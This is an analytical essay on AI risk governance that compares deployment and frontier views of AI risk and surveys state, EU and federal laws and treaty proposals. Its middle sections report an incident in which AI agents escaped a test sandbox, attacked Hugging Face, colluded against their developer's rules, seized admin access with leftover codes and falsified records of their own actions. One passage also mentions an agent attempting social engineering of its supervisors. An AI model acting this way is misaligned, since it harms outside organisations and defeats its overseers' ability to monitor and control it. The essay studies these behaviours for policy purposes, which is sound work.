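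People who fear the model's capability want outsiders to monitor its training and testing, and people who blame OpenAI's managers should want the same, because the managers made their mistakes during those stages.

### Whether a test is already a deployment

A defender of the deployment view can answer that the research model had, in effect, been deployed, because OpenAI had set it to work on computers that turned out to have a path to the internet. A model stored on a disk cannot hack anybody, so the danger arose when people put the model to use, though earlier than the word "deployment" usually suggests. This argument has some merit. If a prototype aircraft crashed into a house on a test flight, we would say the danger came from flying it, even though no airline had bought it.

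This reply makes the deployment view true by definition. If "deployment" means any time a running system can affect something outside itself, then all AI harm comes from deployment, and no incident could count against the view. According to one summary of their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor regard the claim as nearly tautological. But a claim that is true by definition cannot show that people need not "fret as much" about how fast capabilities develop. That conclusion requires deployment to come late and spread gradually, whereas this definition can include testing, which comes early. The first warning at OpenAI came while the company was still training its models.

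To be open to refutation, the view needs a definition that its defenders fix in advance. Suppose a system counts as deployed once its developer offers it to customers or uses it for productive work inside the company, while training and testing do not count. The deployment view could then make any of three claims, each of which evidence could overturn:

| Claim about systems not yet deployed | What would refute it | Evidence so far |
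|---|---|---|
| They do not harm outsiders | A break-in at another organisation during a test | Refuted in July 2026 |
| They do only harm that victims can repair | Deaths, or a long failure of an essential service | No known counterexample |
| People notice and stop them before the harm is severe | Severe harm before anyone notices, or a system its developer cannot shut down | No known counterexample, but OpenAI noticed only after the attack had ended |

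The first claim was always too strong, and Narayanan and Kapoor no longer need it, since they have admitted paying too little attention to risks during development. The third claim, that there will be time to respond, is the one that matters for policy. It has survived, but mostly because of Hugging Face's defences and whatever stopped the leading agents on 12 July. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a claim of their own that could be proved false in *At a glance*, where they sum up an earlier essay with the words "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". A catastrophe within weeks of a model reaching some new level of ability would refute this. The break-in at Hugging Face was sudden, but far too small to refute it.

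Under this definition, a developer's productive use of its own model counts as deployment. This use is difficult for the view to account for because AI companies adopt their own models with little of the usual delay. They may also run them with fewer safeguards than their products have, as OpenAI did in its tests, and the agents are close to the developer's most sensitive systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model found access codes that another model's agents had left behind from an earlier break-in. They used the codes to take administrator control of part of the company's research computing. No customer was involved.

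The distinction between testing and productive use may not last either. Park's *The Sandbox Escape* describes an internal OpenAI model for long tasks that had repeatedly left its sandbox during benchmark tests, which the company disclosed on 20 July. To find out whether a model can do days of real work, companies have to give it realistic work and real tools, so better tests more closely resemble deployment.

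### What the agents were trying to do

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and there is no good evidence that any of the systems was trying to cause one. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score. The security professor Alan Woodward gives the same explanation in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), saying that the agent cheated on the task it was given. An engineer at Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious.

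The agents' actions are better evidence than the language they used to describe them. Their logs contain exclamations of joy at finding other agents and talk of "sacrifice" for the group, and one popular retelling presented the agents as a civilisation with heroes and conspirators. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects that such words are not evidence of emotion or of any grasp of death, and that the drama distracts from the people at OpenAI who ignored the warnings. She is right that the vocabulary proves little, since the models learned it from human writing.

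The agents' actions give some support to worries about misalignment. Over 90% of the 533 agents using the message board at the height of the attack joined in, and Wijk and colleagues report that the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of bounds and unethical. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their own actions. Agents falsified entries in about 7% of the records, though all the examples the investigators found were small experiments. The agents collected passwords, computing power and allies, and tried to hide what they had done, because each of these would help them pass a test, not because they had any grand ambition.

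This is roughly the mechanism behind the paperclip story. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative. One of its assumptions is that capable systems will seek access and resources they were never given. The incident makes that assumption considerably less speculative, but it does not show that a system would pursue them for years or against determined resistance.

The evidence points against self-preservation. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results might help the other agents. This is reassuring about any single agent, but not about groups. In the espionage argument, the defenders' AI may side with the AI it is supposed to watch. In this case, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart cooperated against its rules as soon as they met, and they did so across two different models.

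The investigators had far too many records to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They write that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and that they cannot rule out deliberate deception, though they noticed none. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question people on both sides would most like answered, which is whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

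### The predictions about persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about control also depends on their 2025 predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events (particularly teams with simple automated tools) or at persuading people to act against their own interest. If AI were far better than any human at persuasion, a system might persuade its supervisors to lift its restrictions, however well they had secured their computers.

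The prediction about persuasion looks doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford report that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Both groups are trained, so this undermines the idea that human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible.

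But the study does not test the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. People lose nothing by changing their minds after a debate. Giving to charity costs money, but most donors want to help and may be glad they gave, so a donation is hardly against their interest. A closer test would measure whether AI could get people to reveal a password or make a bad investment more often than a skilled fraudster could. Researchers could do this safely only with invented passwords or small sums. The result might well differ from the study's, because people are more suspicious when they have something to lose.

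For control, though, the exact wording matters less than it seems. A supervisor who gives a system too much access is usually acting against his employer's interest, not his own, and may sincerely believe he is helping. His situation is more like the charity donor's than the fraud victim's. The Claude agent in the British tests attempted this sort of persuasion when it used social engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a good control system does not let one person grant access on the basis of a conversation, and that banks already have such rules for large payments.

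Forecasting is harder to judge. The Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, ranks AI against people, but it does not match the terms of the prediction either, because its questions go well beyond geopolitics and most entrants are individuals, not trained teams with their own software. A program can also gain an advantage by updating hundreds of forecasts every day, which few people have time to do. Such frequent updating would be useful to a government, but it is a different skill from predicting further ahead than a good analyst. A fair test would give an AI system and a trained team the same geopolitical questions and information on the same day, and would run long enough that a few lucky guesses about elections could not decide the result.

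## What national laws regulate: use, release or capability

Researchers disagree about whether a laboratory test counts as deployment, but legislators have to define the term. California defined it in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, but lending it to someone mainly for development or evaluation does not count. Duties triggered by deployment would not have applied to the research model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. Because the definition leaves out internal use, SB 53 has separate rules for it.

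### What triggers a duty

A legislator who holds the deployment view would impose duties on particular uses of AI, such as diagnosing patients or screening job applicants. One who holds the defence-lag view would focus most on release, because that is when attackers gain access to a model, and defenders need warning beforehand. One who holds the frontier view would impose duties from the time a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous, or from when its developer first runs it.

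Capability is hard to write into a statute, since nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. Lawmakers instead use training compute, which a developer can calculate in advance. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The laws of California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26.

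A fixed compute threshold is a poor measure of capability because algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a level of ability that takes 10^26 calculations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A new model with that ability would fall outside the state laws. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

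The table compares the laws enacted so far and the one federal measure. The New York row follows the amending bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026). The Illinois row follows the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| Measure | Who or what it covers | Main trigger | Models not yet released | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
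| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | AI for listed purposes or in regulated products | Sale or use for that purpose | Exempt during research and testing, except tests in real-world conditions | From 2 December 2027 for listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | General-purpose models, presumed above 10^25 calculations | Compute, and release on the EU market | Developer must notify the Commission once it knows a model for the EU market will pass the threshold | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
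| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 calculations; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Compute; release for some duties | Large developers must manage and report risks from internal use | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Same, and a filing before development | Same | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Same, and a yearly audit | Same | From 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
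| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Frontier models whose developers volunteer | Planned release | Government may get up to 30 days' early access | Voluntary |

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the dates when the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses begin to apply, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These rules are the part of the Act closest to the deployment view, and they will now apply last, more than two years after the rules for general-purpose models.

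Those rules require the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. They apply only if the model reaches the European market. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, so long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could therefore automate much of its own research with a model it never sold and have few or no obligations to the Commission under these rules.

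### The three state laws

The three states have adopted a threshold for a catastrophe, although researchers have not agreed on one. Their laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

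The definition covers risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so all three laws reflect the frontier view's main claim that a model can be dangerous before release. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a "framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including when it decides to use a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

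But these duties are mostly about documentation. None of the three laws lets an official forbid a training run or a release because a model is too dangerous. California's law is also weaker than its sponsors first proposed. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement that developers publish their assessments of the risks from internal use. For a company large enough to need a framework, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

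New York comes closest to regulating development itself. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence, because the statement only has to give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Other violations carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, a limit not stated in California's law.

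Illinois added the strongest check with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result, and must be able to see unredacted documents. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

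### The federal government

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. President Trump's order of 2 June tells agencies to set up a scheme that lets developers give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

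The leading bills in Congress have different triggers. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would regulate release. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before releasing it, and could generally release it only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

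The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Two representatives introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* welcomed it as a sign that politicians were taking rogue AI seriously, but said it might be too soon to credit the attack for this. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". It would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a structured test and mainly involved an unreleased model.

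The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, is closer to the state laws. It would require developers of frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and undergo independent review. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the duties would depend on the developer's size. In exchange, states could no longer impose new duties in these areas.

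This bill grew out of a June draft that would have divided federal from state authority at the point of deployment. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, explains that for three years states could not have regulated the development of models specifically, but would have kept their authority over whatever happened at or after deployment. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would have become federal matters.

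This division leaves the states with most of the powers they need if catastrophic risk comes from use. If the risk comes from frontier capability, protection depends on how strong the federal law is, because no state could make up for a weak one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, wants Congress to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he still objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, responded to such criticism on 19 November with an outline that would let stronger state laws survive, but she had not yet published the text.

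The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and AI mattered to many voters. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is still unclear what the new majority will do about AI. President Trump would have to sign any bill unless Congress overrode his veto.

### A faulty tool, a fraud and an accident

Use-based law works best for cases like Epic's sepsis model, a faulty hospital tool. In the European Union, diagnostic software normally counts as a medical device, and the AI Act will add duties to examine the training data, test the system's accuracy and monitor it after sale. Examining the training data might have revealed that the model relied on doctors' earlier prescriptions. But these duties begin only in August 2028, and until then European hospitals must rely on existing medical device rules. In the United States, the Food and Drug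 Administration supervises such devices. The three state laws would not apply, because a sepsis model needs far fewer than 10^26 calculations. The incidents they cover also do not include missed diagnoses, even if a tool built on a frontier model missed hundreds of cases.

In the second case, a criminal downloads an open-weight model and uses it to write phishing emails to thousands of employees. Fraud is illegal with or without AI. AI law can add duties only for the developer, who meets most of them by publishing documents before the criminal downloads the model. In California, the developer of a model above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report on release and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The EU exempts open models from some paperwork but not from its rules on systemic risk, and neither law can recall copies already downloaded.

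The campaign would also not count as a reportable incident under the state laws, since a person directs it and the losses are unlikely to reach $1 billion. If the model is below the threshold, its developer has no duties under these laws. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in the opening findings of SB 53, which state that models behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. An NSA review could delay the release of a dangerous American model and give email providers and employers more time to improve their filters, but the filters would still have to stop the emails.

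An accident during a developer's internal test, such as the Hugging Face attack, is the hardest case, because laws that cover internal use may still not require a report. California lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or injury, and a third requires harm on the scale of the law's definition of catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to produce this behaviour.

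The incident might fit the fourth category, because some agents tampered with the records of their actions during a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not deception. But the company could argue that the tampering was small and did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. If the incident did qualify, California's law would have given OpenAI 15 days after discovering it to report it. The New York and Illinois laws, which will allow 72 hours, were not yet in force. California's law also required OpenAI to have a framework for internal use and to follow it, so the clearest violation might be ignoring its own procedures after the early warnings.

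European law would have helped less. The AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company that believed its sandbox was closed would probably not have thought it was running such a test. The exemption is less certain because some of the agents were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold, but most of the attackers ran on the research model.

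To be sure of learning about such accidents, a legislature would have to require a report whenever a system gained unauthorised access to outside computers, even if nobody was hurt. This would be a small change to the state laws and would produce evidence that both camps want, but it would also lead to many reports about trivial incidents.

### The resilience programme

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it may be a mistake to call a whole field such as insurance or hiring "high-risk", so they would not simply extend the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. An insurer might use AI to decide claims, or only to turn scanned forms into text. They also warn against making the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for every setting in which customers might use it, since the developer cannot know them all in advance.

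Their programme starts from a classification by Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens of four ways to govern a new technology. Governments can analyse risks in advance, take precautions in advance, hold people liable for harm, or build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two suit AI badly because its risks are hard to identify before deployment. Liability works better, though courts may struggle to establish what caused a harm, and fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products. They make resilience the main approach and divide the measures into four categories:

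- **General social resilience.** Governments should protect the foundations of democracy, including a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Knowledge and capacity.** This covers research on AI risks, transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
- **Direct defences.** Examples are early warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
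- **Competition and wide access.** This includes open model releases, making AI widely available for defence, and having several regulators instead of one.

The first three categories are "no regret" policies, meant to help however AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor say the measures in the fourth might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. If many developers had such a system, each would have to keep it under control. They still recommend the fourth, cautiously and for now.

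SB 53 draws on both the frontier and deployment views. It selects developers by compute, as the frontier view suggests, but its requirements are mostly transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which belong to Narayanan and Kapoor's second and third categories. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same nationally, but as introduced it would also weaken the states as independent regulators, contrary to Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth category. Someone who holds the deployment view could therefore support the bill's requirements but oppose its limits on state law.

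The programme offers much less protection against laboratory accidents. Incident reports and whistleblowers help outsiders learn about such accidents, and better defences limit the damage. None of the four categories in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay includes rules for how a company must run its tests. They began to address this gap in September 2026, when they called for clear liability and standards for AI companies' operations.

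### The dispute over "extraordinary" intervention

Derek Thompson accepts that technologies normally go through a dangerous early period before regulation catches up, and his essay gives meatpacking and coal mining as examples. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he thinks that AI is different because new abilities emerge that even its developers did not expect, and that this justifies "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They complain that he does not define such regulations, and offer three criteria of their own.

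An intervention is more extraordinary if it is precautionary, meaning it responds to predicted harm rather than harm that has occurred, especially if a less restrictive alternative would work. It is also more extraordinary if it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, as when a government limits what AI companies can release because criminals might misuse it, or if it bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these three criteria an intervention meets, the stronger the justification it needs.

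These criteria separate measures that people often lump together. The compulsory NSA review would be precautionary and would restrict companies because of what others might do, but Congress would have to pass it in the normal way. Narayanan and Kapoor placed the voluntary testing scheme, which was still a rumour when they wrote, fairly low on the scale. They thought it could help defenders if the government ran it well.

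Narayanan and Kapoor also make a slippery-slope argument. Because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, they expect people to get around any restriction, and governments to demand more power each time this happens. They ask supporters of intervention whether they would restrict open-weight models, require approval for every release, or stop AI researchers from moving abroad. They expect the demands to grow with each advance in AI, and later with other technologies, if supporters cannot say where they would stop.

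Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples only partly support this. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose original version would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covered people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions. In both cases the government overreached, as they say, but later retreated. Their dynamite example is more worrying because they link the bombings that followed its invention to a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance.

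Supporters of intervention can also answer the question about limits by pointing to the state laws, which set fixed thresholds for compute, revenue and harm that legislators must vote to change. Legislators could still go further, but critics would have a definite text to defend against the next demand, which an emergency power would not give them.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience but concede that governments have not built it, and they call the policy response so far "underwhelming". By May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety research. They conclude that if policymakers don't invest heavily in resilience, they will be forced into extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well.

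This concession gives Thompson's side its best argument. By Narayanan and Kapoor's first criterion, a restriction is harder to justify if a workable alternative exists. Better defences in every hospital would be an excellent alternative to restricting a model that can hack hospitals, but a government cannot use defences that nobody has paid for. If a dangerous model is ready for release next month, the government has to compare the restriction with the defences hospitals have now. A few months' delay could prevent real harm, even though the capability will spread eventually.

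The argument supports a temporary restriction more than a permanent one. A hospital that needs 18 months to replace its equipment gains little from a four-month delay unless someone starts replacing it. A government that delays a release but spends nothing on repairs will face the same choice with the next model, and will probably ask for a longer delay. The slippery slope that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is therefore a danger, but mainly for governments that restrict AI instead of building resilience.

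The three criteria for judging whether a policy is extraordinary also support rules for internal testing. Suppose Congress required developers to isolate dangerous tests properly and stop them after an unexplained escape. The rule would not be extraordinary by any of the criteria, because it would respond to harm that has already happened, restrict the companies that caused it, and pass through normal legislation. It would still regulate a model before anyone outside the company could use it.

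### What both camps want, and what the law requires

The authors of the two 2025 essays agreed on a good deal of policy in their November 2025 statement in Asterisk. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and not to give today's systems independent control of critical things such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. They consider the spread of AI through the economy generally good, partly because defenders can use it. The rest of their proposals concern what developers disclose and what governments know. Existing laws already do some of this:

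| Joint proposal | Laws that already do it |
|---|---|
| Developers disclose their safety measures | California; New York from 2027; Illinois frameworks from 2028 |
| Independent auditors evaluate systems during training and at the end | Illinois in part, from 2028 |
| Better protection for whistleblowers | California; Illinois from 2027 |
| Legal protection for independent researchers | Neither California nor New York |
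| Technical expertise in government | New York in part, through a new office in its financial regulator |
| No independent AI control of critical systems | No general ban; the EU will require human oversight of AI safety components in critical infrastructure from December 2027 |
| Fast public information about progress and incidents | California in part; New York and Illinois in part later |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires independent audits and that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois also goes further than California on whistleblowers. Large developers there will have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on how they are addressing the problem.

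Even the Illinois audit falls short of the joint proposal, whose signatories want auditors to evaluate the safety of AI systems during training and again when it ends. The Illinois auditor checks once a year whether the company has complied with the law, including its own framework, and whether its internal controls work. A company with a weak framework could follow it and pass. An auditor might still have noticed that OpenAI's incident team did not know what its colleagues had seen, since this is a failure of internal control.

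The widest gap between the state laws and what both camps want concerns secrecy. Both camps fear rapid progress that nobody outside a company knows about, and they want the public to learn quickly about capabilities, safety methods and incidents. Under the state laws, developers send most information about internal use to officials, who must keep it confidential. The public will get yearly reports with anonymous, combined figures on incidents, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If a model deceived its developer in California in February 2027, the state might not disclose it publicly until January 2028, and then without naming the company.

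## Whether either view calls for binding international rules

California can make OpenAI report an accident, but its law does not apply to a laboratory in China or protect a hospital in Australia. Governments can close such gaps only through agreements with each other. Further premises are needed to conclude from the deployment view that national rules are enough, or from the frontier view that a treaty is needed, though both inferences seem natural.

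### The case for national rules

Narayanan and Kapoor do not set out an argument about international rules in one place. Their two essays for the Knight First Amendment Institute suggest this one:

1. An accident with AI mainly harms the country that failed to prevent it.
2. Each government therefore has its own reasons to regulate the use of AI, and countries are unlikely to compete by lowering their safety standards.
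3. Defences against misuse, such as email filters and secure hospital computers, protect the likely victims directly, so each country can build its own.
4. No agreement could keep powerful AI in a few hands for long.
5. National rules, supported by international cooperation, are therefore enough.

The conclusion goes slightly beyond what they write, which is that international cooperation "must also play an important role".

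The premises about accidents rest on the comparison with nuclear power, which had no arms race like the one in nuclear weapons. The original Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that people living near the reactors bore the risk, and that backlash severely held back the industry in many countries. Governments were cautious out of self-interest, perhaps excessively so.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit this comparison to accidents with otherwise harmless applications. They set aside cyberattacks on foreign countries, which they treat as misuse, and exclude military AI altogether. The comparison therefore can't show that a treaty is unnecessary for guarding against terrorists or a rival's army.

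The history of nuclear power only partly supports national rules, even for accidents. In 1986, fallout from the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine reached much of Europe, and the Soviet authorities announced the accident only after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a binding convention that required early notification of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, but national regulators remained in charge of reactors.

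AI accidents may cross borders more easily than nuclear fallout does. No Australian law on how hospitals use AI would have kept OpenAI's models out of the country's Medicare data. The premise that accidents stay within one country is plausible for a faulty sepsis tool, but not for an agent with internet access.

### The case for a treaty

The argument from the frontier view runs as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable system is dangerous wherever someone builds it.
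2. More than one country can build such a system.
3. The harm would not stop at the builder's border.
4. No country will hold back while others continue.
5. Only a binding agreement can therefore prevent the danger.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues defend a version of this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares heads. They think that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping its development. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years if both countries paused.

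The premise that no country will hold back alone is questionable. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. He now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. If he is right, a pause by one country could gain more than six months, and a national law could be a step towards a treaty. A Chinese company could still close the existing gap with American companies, even if its progress then slowed.

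The premise also fits badly with the belief that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it. If two governments both believed this, neither would gain by building one, and a treaty would mainly need to reassure each that the other still believed it. If they instead thought the first to build a superintelligence would dominate the other, each would be tempted to cheat, and a treaty would need inspections and penalties. An agreement would therefore be easier to keep if governments accepted the frontier view's most alarming claim than if they accepted only that AI would be very powerful.

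Kokotajlo makes a related point by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons. A country's own arsenal is very unlikely to explode by accident, and a president cannot use it to become a dictator at home. Kokotajlo thinks AI could turn on its owners or help a leader become a dictator. These dangers would give governments a selfish reason for caution, much like the one Narayanan and Kapoor see in nuclear power. But Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop.

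### What decides the level of rule

International cooperation is costly, and not every problem with AI needs it. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, offer a way to choose. They compare nine areas of policy on data, computing power and models, using four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

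- **Cross-border effects.** One country's decisions affect people in another.
- **Regulatory arbitrage.** Companies can move to wherever the rules are weakest.
- **Uneven capacity.** Some governments lack the expertise or money to regulate AI themselves.
- **Interoperability.** Rules and standards work better if they are compatible between countries.

Dennis and colleagues find strong benefits from international rules for providers of computing power. None of their factors depends on whether the risk arises when a company develops a model or when somebody uses it.

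If the frontier view is right and all the frontier developers are in one country, a strict law in that country could cover most of the danger until a developer elsewhere caught up. This is close to the situation in November 2026, when the newest leading models came from three American companies. Congress could pass such a law without China's agreement. Countries without a frontier developer, such as Australia, would be safer too, but only while Congress kept the law. They therefore have the strongest interest in international rules, although they also have the least power to obtain them.

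Suppose the deployment view is right and dangerous capabilities have spread widely. A criminal in one country could run an open-weight model on rented computers in a second and attack a hospital in a third. The hospital could still defend itself, but the local police would need help from two other governments to catch the criminal.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA, one of the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, also depends on other countries. If 40 countries require suppliers to screen and one does not, a terrorist will try to order from a supplier in that country. Narayanan and Kapoor's own programme therefore gives governments a reason to want a binding international minimum standard.

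The level of rule depends on at least four questions:

| Question | Why it matters | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How many countries are at the frontier? | National law can cover one or two countries, but not many | American companies lead, and Chinese open-weight models are months behind |
| Does the harm cross borders? | If not, each country can protect itself | Attacks on computers do, but a faulty hospital tool usually doesn't |
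| Can countries verify compliance? | Without verification, a treaty may restrain only the honest | Large data centres are hard to hide, but research is easier to conceal |
| How much time is there? | Treaties usually take longer than national laws | Forecasts differ by decades |

Timing is a problem for the frontier view. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right, a treaty is urgent, but governments have very little time to negotiate one and build the equipment to verify it. National laws may be the only rules they can pass in time. If the dangerous systems are decades away, governments have plenty of time to negotiate, but also more time to strengthen their defences.

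### Whether nonproliferation can work

Narayanan and Kapoor's critics most dispute their premise that no agreement could keep AI in a few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor count export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight models as nonproliferation. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that even the most expensive training costs little for a government. Criminals can ignore licences. Inspectors could watch the data centres where companies train models, but they would have to watch more places as training gets cheaper.

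Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Their draft treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the trend continued, training a model that now requires 16 chips would take about five after one year and less than one after three years. Inspectors would then have to monitor small businesses and perhaps private homes.

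Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must also stop the research that makes training cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor see the falling costs as a reason not to attempt nonproliferation at all. Both sides expect limits on computing alone to fail eventually, but they disagree about whether governments could or should suppress part of a scientific field.

It might be possible to watch the researchers, since Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But one discovery could undermine the agreement. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress in efficiency, and they acknowledge that another such advance could come with little warning.

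Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nonproliferation is brittle. It could break down if a model's parameters leaked, alignment techniques failed or an adversary trained its own model, and a country that had relied on it would have few other defences. They add in their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, whereas new digital technologies would keep requiring new restrictions. This is a good argument against relying on a treaty alone but a weaker one against combining a treaty with better defences, although the two would compete for officials' attention.

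They also object that nonproliferation would concentrate the market in a few companies. The AI Futures Project, which favours rules for companies and agreements between states, replied that open-source developers are not the target. It said that most attempts to regulate AI safety had included exemptions for open-source projects, and that rules for large companies would even strengthen these projects' position against those companies.

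This reply holds for the AI Futures Project's own position, but not for every proposal. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would prohibit any training run using more than 10^24 calculations. By the estimates they cite, two existing open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times that many. The treaty would not recall these models, but it would have prevented their developers from training them had it been in force.

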